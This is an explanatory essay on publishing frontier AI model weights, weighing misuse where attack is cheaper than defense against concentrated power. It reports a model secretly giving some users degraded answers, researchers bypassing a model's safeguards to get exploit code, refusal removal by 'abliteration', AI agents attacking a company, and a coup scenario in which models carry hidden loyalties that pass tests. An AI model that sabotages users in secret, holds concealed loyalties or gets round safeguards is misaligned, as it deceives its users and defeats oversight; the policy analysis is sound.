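# Open release of frontier AI models when attack is cheaper than defense

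## What open distribution is, and when attack outruns defense

Open distribution means spreading advanced AI capability widely, chiefly by publishing model weights so that anyone can download and run them. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published weights, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models, usually called frontier models, on their own servers and sell access to them. Supporters argue that open distribution prevents a few firms or governments from monopolizing the technology. Critics answer that it also equips people who want to do harm, and that nobody can take the capability back. The strength of their objection depends largely on whether attacking or defending costs less in a given field.

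### From hosted access to free download

For practical purposes, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a strong model is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who obtains the weights has the model without needing the resources to develop it.

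An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it. Licenses may also forbid certain uses, but people can ignore them. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. For misuse, whether people can get the weights therefore matters more than what the license permits.

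*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six arrangements for access to a model: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests to the model), download, and fully open release with data and code included. Staged release is a schedule that a developer can combine with the others. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases.

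A hosted model, whether reached through an app or an API, runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can read users' requests, limit how fast they send them, fix a fault for everyone at once, close an account, or switch the model off. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Monitoring is far from perfect, since a user who can only type requests can still sometimes trick a model into answering a forbidden one.

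Gated sharing means the developer gives the file to people it has approved, such as academic researchers. The developer can turn applicants away and sue anyone who breaks the terms, but it cannot see what happens on a recipient's computer or reliably tell whether the recipient has passed the file on. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, but grants that it creates some barrier. Even a brief hosted phase may not keep the weights private. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

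Once someone downloads an open model, its developer has almost no control over that copy. The developer can publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home. Users who have their own copy can fairly easily remove the model's trained tendency to refuse requests. One method is called "abliteration", and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, returns more than 8,000 results.

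### The same file on very different computers

Open models vary widely in the hardware they need. A model normally has to fit in fast memory while it runs. At one byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights (the size of Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026) takes about 30 gigabytes, which a good desktop machine can provide. A model with a trillion weights takes about a terabyte, which requires a server full of specialized chips. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025 were roughly 400 times the size of others.

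People praise open models because they can run them privately, adapt them, and count on them not to disappear or change overnight. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that only models small enough for consumer hardware offer these benefits, because hardly anyone will run bigger ones at home. He probably overstates this, since a hospital or university can rent suitable machines and keep much of that independence, though it would then depend on whoever owns the machines.

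What users can do with an open model also depends on their computing power. A company with ten thousand chips can run many copies at once, while a lone user with the same file may run only one, slowly. This limits both small businesses and small-time criminals, although one copy may be enough for a hacker who needs only one successful break-in. Most open models are also less capable than frontier models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, closed models held the top eight places on a widely used ranking in October 2026, with open ones a few months behind.

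### Bricks and passwords

If a street has a thousand shop windows and one guard can watch ten of them, a vandal who throws one brick a night can choose any of the other 990. If both sides then get ten times the resources, ten guards watch a hundred windows and ten vandals choose among the other nine hundred. The street now loses ten windows a night, up from one. Protecting the windows takes far more resources than breaking them, and growth on both sides has left the shopkeepers worse off.

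With passwords, defense has the advantage over attack. Each random lowercase letter the owner adds multiplies by 26 the number of combinations a guesser may have to try. If everyone's computers became a thousand times faster, the owner could add three letters, which would multiply the guesser's work by 17,576 and make the password safer than before.

The street is offense-dominant: causing a given harm costs much less than preventing it, so defenders lose ground as both sides gain capability. Password guessing is defense-dominant, because preventing the harm becomes easier relative to causing it as both sides gain capability. Scholars of war worked on the idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, proposed comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the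 forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, generalized this to other kinds of attack:

R = D / A

Here D is the defender's investment, and A is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a chosen degree of success. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defense worth $1 million, R is one third. A higher R means an easier attack. The formula lets R change with D because, in the street example, a hundred guards could watch every window and remove the vandals' advantage.

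Older writing used "offense dominant" more loosely. Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, held that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and called a situation offense dominant when conquest was merely easier than usual. It helps to check which sense a writer means, because "attack has become easier" is a much weaker claim than "attack is cheaper than defense".

It also makes little sense to ask whether AI in general favors attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe speak of *an* offense-defense balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The difference is clearest between software and human bodies. Buterin imagines bug-finding programs so good and so widely shared that every developer runs one before releasing code, leaving nothing to exploit for attackers who have the same programs. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that nobody can rewrite a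 human body that way when someone finds a weakness in it. Vaccines are slow and indirect by comparison. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a similar example, in which even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The evidence on biology is still thin, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage there.

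Whether attack outruns defense depends on the period as much as the field. Buterin's forecast of bug-free software is about the long run, and he said it felt very far away. Until then, a good deal depends on who defends their systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that favorable calculations about cyberdefense assume companies invest in it. Attack may outrun defense for a town council running ten-year-old machines while, at the same time, a software firm that repairs its code within hours stays ahead of attackers.

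*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that an overall verdict on whether AI favors attack or defense is very useful, since the goal of pushing the balance toward defense stays the same either way. That seems right for someone choosing which defenses to fund. A developer about to publish weights can less easily do without an estimate, because it cannot undo the release if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

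### Misuse by many, domination by a few

Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to its capabilities, and some will use them for fraud, break-ins or worse. Where attack is easier than defense, a few of these people may do more damage than everyone else can prevent.

Keeping weights private creates a different danger, concentration of power, in which so few actors control decisive AI capability that others can no longer check them. This danger comes from the same controls that make hosted models safer. A developer that can cut off a would-be poisoner can also cut off a journalist, a competitor or an entire country, and so can a government that commands the developer. In the interview, Buterin described the extreme version as a Big Brother from which there is no escape.

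Many people take both dangers seriously. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. She was also the lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. Some supporters of open models also have a commercial interest in them. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, was among the more than 70 companies that urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights.

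Crossing the two choices of distribution with the two kinds of world gives four characteristic outcomes.

| | Defense-favoring world | Offense-favoring world |
|---|---|---|
| **Open distribution** | Many people hold the capability, defenders use it to close weaknesses faster than attackers find them, and no single supplier can dictate terms. | Anyone with a motive and enough hardware can do serious harm, and nobody can withdraw the means. |
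| **Restricted distribution** | A few firms or governments gain power over everyone else in exchange for protection that people mostly did not need. | Fewer people can attack, and everybody else depends on the restraint and the security of those who still can. |

The lower right cell deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because where attack is cheap, it is also cheap for the few holders. Garfinkel and Dafoe recall an argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis that when offense gains the advantage, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. So in the fields where withholding looks most prudent, the holders could also do the most with what they keep.

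A real decision rarely falls into one column, because a general-purpose model is released whole, and the weights that help a programmer fix a bug may also help somebody culture a pathogen. A developer can separate these uses to some extent by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. The bottom row assumes that restriction works, which many supporters of open weights deny.

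People who accept everything above can still disagree about what to do, and they tend to part on five questions:

1. Who gains when a capability spreads, attackers or defenders?
2. Whom does withholding a model delay, and for how long? An attacker may have a substitute, such as a rival's release or a stolen copy. The better the substitutes, the smaller the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.
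3. What can people undo afterwards? Nobody can recall published weights, but a concentration of power may also harden into lock-in, a distribution of power that those outside it can no longer reverse.
4. Can governments stop the spread of weights at all? Most of the capable open models now come from China, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has yet to settle how it will balance openness against control.
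5. Do published weights actually keep power dispersed, when a few companies own most of the machines that run the largest models?

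## The case for open release as a guard against concentrated power

Most people who want weights published accept that some users will do harm with them, but worry more about who would control the models otherwise. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made this case early in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argued against proposals to license AI developers. He warned that licensing could leave the strongest models to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. Those groups could become more powerful than any state, he wrote, and large gaps in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

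Selling subscriptions is very different from subduing a society, so much of the argument depends on the steps that could lead from one to the other. The first steps are ordinary business.

### Depending on a provider

When a company builds on a hosted model, the provider decides the price, the usage limits, which requests the model refuses and which version runs. Niels Provos, a security engineer, points out in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (2026) that the provider can change all of these while the company's own code stays the same. He compares hosted models with the other tools programmers rely on. A programmer can keep the version of a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) that she tested and run it for as long as she likes, but she has no copy of a hosted model to go back to if the provider alters or retires it.

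Provos believes AI companies sell below cost to build this dependence. He cites Uber, which used up its annual budget for Anthropic's tools in the first months of 2026 and then capped each employee at $1,500 per tool per month. But Uber ran up those bills because its engineers used the tools heavily, and it was able to limit them. The example is good evidence that firms rely on hosted models, but it does little to show that providers have exploited them.

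A provider can also change what a model does without telling the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) disclosed an unusual safeguard. If people seemed to be using Fable to develop frontier models, it would give them worse answers in a way they could not detect, instead of refusing or switching them to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company replaced the safeguard within days with a visible switch to another of its models. Provos wrote afterwards that he had used Fable only on code where hidden sabotage wouldn't matter, since he had no way to rule it out.

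Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, cared less about whether the safeguard was a good idea than about who had chosen it. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of partners could use, for cyberdefense. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

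Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable back on sale, so the results deserve some caution. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

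The government let some American organizations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. Axios counted 18 days from the withdrawal to the lifting of the controls (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The headline of Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

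The episode proved to supporters of open weights that access to a hosted model can be revoked. Customers in dozens of countries had done nothing wrong and had no say. Provos recounts press reports that Amazon's chief executive had personally taken the findings to senior officials, although Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the episode as a lesson that relying on a few American suppliers is dangerous. Provos concluded that "resilience requires a model no one else can recall."

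The damage was limited, since Anthropic's other models stayed online. Hosting also let Anthropic add a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If the government had been right about the danger, this would have been the right kind of repair, and a developer can't impose it on a model with open weights. However, the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, expected it to make Fable harder to use for defensive work.

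### Ruling without anyone's consent

Being able to switch off a chatbot isn't enough for a government to rule its citizens. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and they lose power when enough of those people refuse. Clerks can leak documents, and workers can strike. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

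Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation, which now limits their power. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could replace human staff with systems that obey only him. He would no longer depend on military officers, tax collectors or the people who watch the opposition, all of whom can refuse orders. Citizens would also lose some bargaining power, because a strike matters less to a ruler whose economy runs without the strikers.

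Someone who does not command the army could instead seize power through what the three authors call secret loyalties. For example, the head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in every test but serve him at a chosen moment. The army might then buy military robots that run on the model, and the robots could pass their security checks and carry out a coup for him months later. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a hidden loyalty might also pass from one generation of models to the next.

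Fable's hidden safeguard was a very mild version of this, since Anthropic announced it in writing and used it to enforce a policy rather than to carry out a plot. But it showed that a provider can design a model to work quietly against some of its users, and that those users would struggle to notice.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that a few people inside an AI company or a government might be the only ones with access to systems far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Even without robots, they could use that lead to gain more and more power until nobody could stop them.

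Nobody has staged such a coup, and AI that could replace most of an army does not exist. The argument is a forecast, and how seriously to take it depends on how capable one expects AI to become. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend narrower measures than publishing weights: AI companies should audit their models for secret loyalties and share the best systems with several independent parties, and governments should buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Supporters of open weights share much of their analysis of the danger but would make the models available to everyone.

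### What a downloaded copy changes

Customers can avoid depending on a supplier by running the model on their own machines. They can keep one version indefinitely, and no company or ministry can switch it off remotely. Provos applies this argument even to Chinese models. Using the hosted service of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, would only replace one foreign supplier with another, but someone who downloads the weights and runs them locally does not depend on the goodwill of Beijing or Washington.

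Published weights also hold down prices, even for customers who never use them. Any company with suitable machines can sell access to the same open model, so its price should fall toward the cost of running it. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 to a firm on each job. With no alternative, the provider can charge almost $10. If an open model does the job less well, so its work is worth $7, and costs $1 to run, the firm gains $6 by using it and will pay the closed model's provider at most $4. If the open model's work were worth only $2, the provider could charge up to $9.

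Being able to switch to an open model protects customers in proportion to how good that model is. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a January 2026 study in which open models averaged more than 90 percent of closed models' performance. Open models may still fall short on the jobs for which a firm most needs AI.

Open release is supposed to guard against hidden behavior by letting outsiders inspect the model. With the weights, they can test it as often as they like, examine its internal workings, and know that nobody has changed it between tests. They can also read all the reasoning text the model writes before it answers, which Provos says hosted providers increasingly shorten or withhold. Access to the weights would have made something like Fable's hidden safeguard harder to maintain, because a user could have compared the model with an untouched copy.

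Open release would do less against a secret loyalty in an army's robots. Testers may miss a loyalty that appears only under conditions they never think to create. More importantly, outsiders can inspect only the models that developers publish, and an army might well use an unpublished one. A law could require the armed forces to use published models, but then the country's enemies could search them for weaknesses too.

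Published weights also cannot give soldiers back their power to refuse. What supporters can offer here is a counterweight. If opposition parties, courts, newspapers and smaller countries have AI close to the best, they can look for wrongdoing, protect their networks and organize resistance, and the would-be ruler no longer has an overwhelming lead. (Whether they would have enough computers to do this is a further problem.)

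Supporters who make this argument have to defend releasing the kind of model that critics fear most. A firm that wants to escape an overpriced supplier may need only a decent model that is a year old, but people who want to check someone with the best AI in the world need something close to the best. So far, developers have tended to release weaker, safer models. According to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Ben Brooks in AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than the hosted models of the day. Brooks thinks keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could bring "digital feudalism", and if he is right, releasing only weaker models would not prevent it.

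### The companies and people who make the case

The best-known statement of the position is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organized by Microsoft and dated 24 July. NVIDIA's copy has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. The number passed 70 within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's August copy lists about 270, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, which were not among the first 25.

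The signatories want AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They mean mainly economic power, and their examples are startups that cannot afford to train a model and customers who do not want to be locked into one supplier. They call a small number of closed models "single points of failure". They ask the US government to help researchers and startups get computing power and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accept that some ways of extracting value from closed models are unlawful.

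OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed frontier models, signed the letter, but signing does not commit them to publishing anything. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still keep its own best model closed, so the long list of names is better evidence of opposition to a ban than of support for open frontier models. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which, as Willison notes, it denied ever having advocated a ban.

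The Cato Institute worries more about the state than about AI companies. It thinks open and closed models suit different jobs and objects to government choosing between them because that would damage innovation and liberty. In one example, it wrongly says Anthropic's Claude attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's own incident report of August 2026 attributes the attack to OpenAI's agents. The mistake does not affect the argument about liberty, which rests on what governments could do with power over information and services.

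Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do important work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, and he explicitly rejects openness at all costs. He recalls that the designers of the internet's basic protocols left them open for anyone to build on, and he wants a research commons with enough public and private money, computing power and staff to work near the frontier. This would cost much more than simply not restricting open-weight releases, and it might not require publishing every model the commons makes.

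In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez share the worry about a few companies dominating AI. They think people are being asked to choose between that and powerful open models without adequate oversight, and they reject the choice. They would rather ask how to decentralize innovation while taking safety seriously.

### Where the argument needs defenders to keep up

The points about switching suppliers and lower prices hold whether AI favors attackers or defenders. A hospital that can leave an overpriced AI supplier pays less even if criminals have downloaded the same model, though it may spend the savings on security. Other parts of the argument hold only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers from the spread of AI, a condition its proponents seldom mention.

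The letter's signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities". Defenders do need them, but such models are enough only where defense takes about as many resources as attack, which was not the case in the shop-window example. The signatories discuss cyberattacks, where that condition is most plausible because people can repair software, but they do not mention biological weapons.

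Supporters of open release also compare open models with open-source software, where many readers find mistakes that a single company would miss. When someone finds a flaw in the software, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it to protect themselves. But if an open model's flaw is that it will help somebody make a poison, the poisoner has no reason to install a fix. Finding that flaw is useful only if people can then act on it outside the model, such as by guarding the ingredients.

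Konwinski relies on a similar idea when he writes that "Safety is error correction" and gives aviation as an example. Aviation became safer because investigators studied crashes and airlines fixed their planes. That works when each accident does limited harm and the fix reaches every aircraft. It would work much less well if one crash could kill a million people, or if anyone could keep flying the faulty plane.

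Provos makes a similar assumption about the Fable order. He says that open models can already find new software vulnerabilities from start to finish, so export controls on one hosted model take that model away from law-abiding customers and leave everyone else with the capability. If he is right, the order did little good, but attackers also already have a capable tool that nobody can withdraw. Whether this is good depends on whether defenders use such tools faster than attackers, which he does not try to show.

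The counterweight argument is the weakest. It assumes that a newspaper or a small country with good AI can protect itself from someone with slightly better AI. When attack takes far fewer resources than defense, a good model would be more useful to the newspaper for hurting its enemies than for protecting itself. That threat might make a would-be dictator hesitate, but the same model would be available to any extremist group that could rent a server. Frightened citizens might well ask their government to take emergency powers. Some dictatorships begin that way, so open release could help concentrate power.

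Howard acknowledges that the balance between defending society and "empowering society to defend itself" is delicate. But empowering people is an attractive policy only if they can then defend themselves.

Among the people most worried about concentrated power, Buterin addresses this problem most openly. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues for "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism (the d can also stand for decentralized or democratic), which means deliberately speeding up technologies that make defense easier, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. His reason is partly political. Small communities can govern themselves where defense is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but where attack is easy they need a powerful protector, who tends to stay in charge.

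He therefore treats defenders' advantage as something people have to build. He also does not think openness is always the only alternative to monopoly. In polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolize it. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed that, if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. This proposal is very different from the July letter, though both are based on a fear of concentrated power.

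Buterin's version still has a timing problem, because a developer can publish a model in an afternoon, while putting clean air into every school would take many years. His reasoning supports the open release of models whose misuse today's defenses can handle, but it suggests building the defenses before releasing a model that could do much more harm.

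## The case for withholding dangerous models when attacks are cheap

Buterin wants people to build defenses before developers release much more dangerous models, which works only if somebody can build those defenses. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would follow if nobody could defend against some invention. People who want dangerous models withheld often reason the same way, though Bostrom was not writing about open weights.

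### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful.

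Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes an atomic bomb possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

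In this version of history, Szilard has to persuade other physicists to keep quiet, but he can't tell them why without spreading the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the students it sends home will wonder why, and some will guess right. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret in protest, and scientists abroad will discover it anyway. The government could then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, although people still blow up many cities in it.

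Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless society first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

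Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more skeptical. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he warned against making policy from extreme cases. The lack of such data is a fair objection to people who say the danger is already growing. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because the bomb he imagines would give no warning before somebody discovered how to make it. But Hanson is right that people can justify almost any policy with a frightening enough story, and some of Bostrom's remedies are drastic.

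Bostrom considers four responses. People could restrict technological development, but he thinks stopping it altogether would itself be a catastrophe, so he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. They could also try to change human motives, but that would achieve little unless it reached nearly everyone. He thinks halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to use a new weapon, and if one is enough, halving a group of several thousand would still leave far more than needed.

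The other two remedies are policing that catches people before they act and global governance strong enough to bind every state. Bostrom thinks only the two together would protect against most black balls. He illustrates the policing with a deliberately Orwellian-named "freedom tag", a set of cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck while software monitors them for suspicious behavior. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He grants that such a system could help despots, and he does not claim to have shown that people should build it.

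Withholding a model is a small measure by comparison, and it resembles one of his partial measures. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it. Hosted models already work this way, since customers get the output and the company keeps the model. People who hate the idea of the freedom tag therefore have a reason to accept some withholding, because a society may resort to mass surveillance if everyone has the means of mass destruction.

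### A million users

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, and the danger they pose depends on how many of them get the means to attack.

Suppose N people can use a dangerous model, and each has the same small probability p of attempting a catastrophic attack with it in a given year. Each of them refrains with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, they all refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one attempt is:

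P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the chance p that a given user attempts an attack in a year is one in a million, an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured it. With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 0.1%, and with a million users it is 63%. If defenses stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through in a year with a million users is about 1%.

| Users | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance that at least one succeeds if defenses stop 99% |
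|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

The table shows that wide access, which is supposed to guard against monopoly, can itself be dangerous. A million users with good defenses pose about ten times the risk of a thousand users with none, and society may well accept that to avoid a monopoly. Without defenses, the million users pose more than 600 times the risk. A hundredfold increase in users cancels the benefit of stopping 99% of attempts.

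Real people do not decide independently, however. If attackers always work in cells of ten, a million users with the same p still produce an average of one attacker a year, but only a tenth of a cell, so the chance of at least one attempt drops from 63% to about 10%. People also face the same obstacles. There might be an even chance that the model cannot get amateurs past some difficult laboratory step, making p zero, and an even chance that it can, making p two in a million. The average p is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt falls from 63% to 43%.

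The formula tends to overstate the chance of at least one attack when people's behavior is linked, but the bad years would be worse because the attacks would come together. Defenses can fail together too. A 99% success rate might mean that one attacker in a hundred gets through, or that in one year out of a hundred the defense fails completely and every attacker succeeds.

A hosted model may have many millions of users, so the number of users doesn't distinguish it from an open one. Hosting can make each user less likely to attempt an attack, and it can allow better defenses. Someone who expects the company to report him may not try, whereas a user with his own copy has no company watching him. This difference matters less if he could have carried out the same attack with another tool.

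### One developer is enough

The same formula applies to the developers who decide whether to publish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found that when each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the group will act too often, even if every member wants what is best for everyone.

Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The developer who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not,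 and the rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

They suggest that the members of the group share their evidence, or hold a majority vote and stick to the result. Each member could also demand a larger apparent benefit before acting, because if she is the only one who wants to act, the others have probably noticed something she missed. In one version of their model, where estimates typically miss the truth by about one unit, each person in a group of two should act only if the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 units. In a group of four, the threshold rises to one unit.

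A developer who holds back alone changes very little, because the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is still 61%. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a much stronger argument for a rule covering all ten than for one company's restraint. It also applies in reverse when several people can each block a release. If ten regulators each had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly using it, they would stop a good release 65% of the time.

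AI companies do not fit the model exactly. They use similar tests and watch one another, so they may tend to be right or wrong together, which would lower the 65%. They also make money from what they release. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of a wrong release to 20%, the chance that at least one made the mistake would rise to 89%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly favor conformity. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Much scientific progress came from people their contemporaries wanted to stop. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember defiance that succeeded better than defiance that failed,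 and that past societies were so deferential that they benefited from a little extra defiance.

This record is also hard to learn from because it contains only mistakes that civilization survived. Ellsberg's leak could have embarrassed a government or perhaps cost soldiers' lives, but it could not have started a pandemic. The case for letting mavericks act is good when others can repair the damage, as they probably can with most open models today.

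### What Amodei asked for

On 27 July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the industry's open letter and proposed a rule for all developers. US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

Amodei rejected a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret for its army.

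He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones for these attacks, but he does not think banning American businesses from using them would help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He would rather see governments keep powerful chips from China, stop companies from distilling rival models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He speaks well of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

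The open letter said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei replies that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He is especially worried about biology, where an attack might take far less time than the defense against it. He wants to settle such questions with tests. Tests could answer only part of them, because they can measure what a model helps a novice do but not how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

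Someone can oppose a general ban on open weights and still support blocking particular releases. The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails testing. The developer of a hosted model could add safeguards and try again, but the developer of an open one might have to remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private. Amodei thinks new training methods may make open models safer, citing research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. If those methods fail, mandatory testing could effectively ban open release of the most dangerous models.

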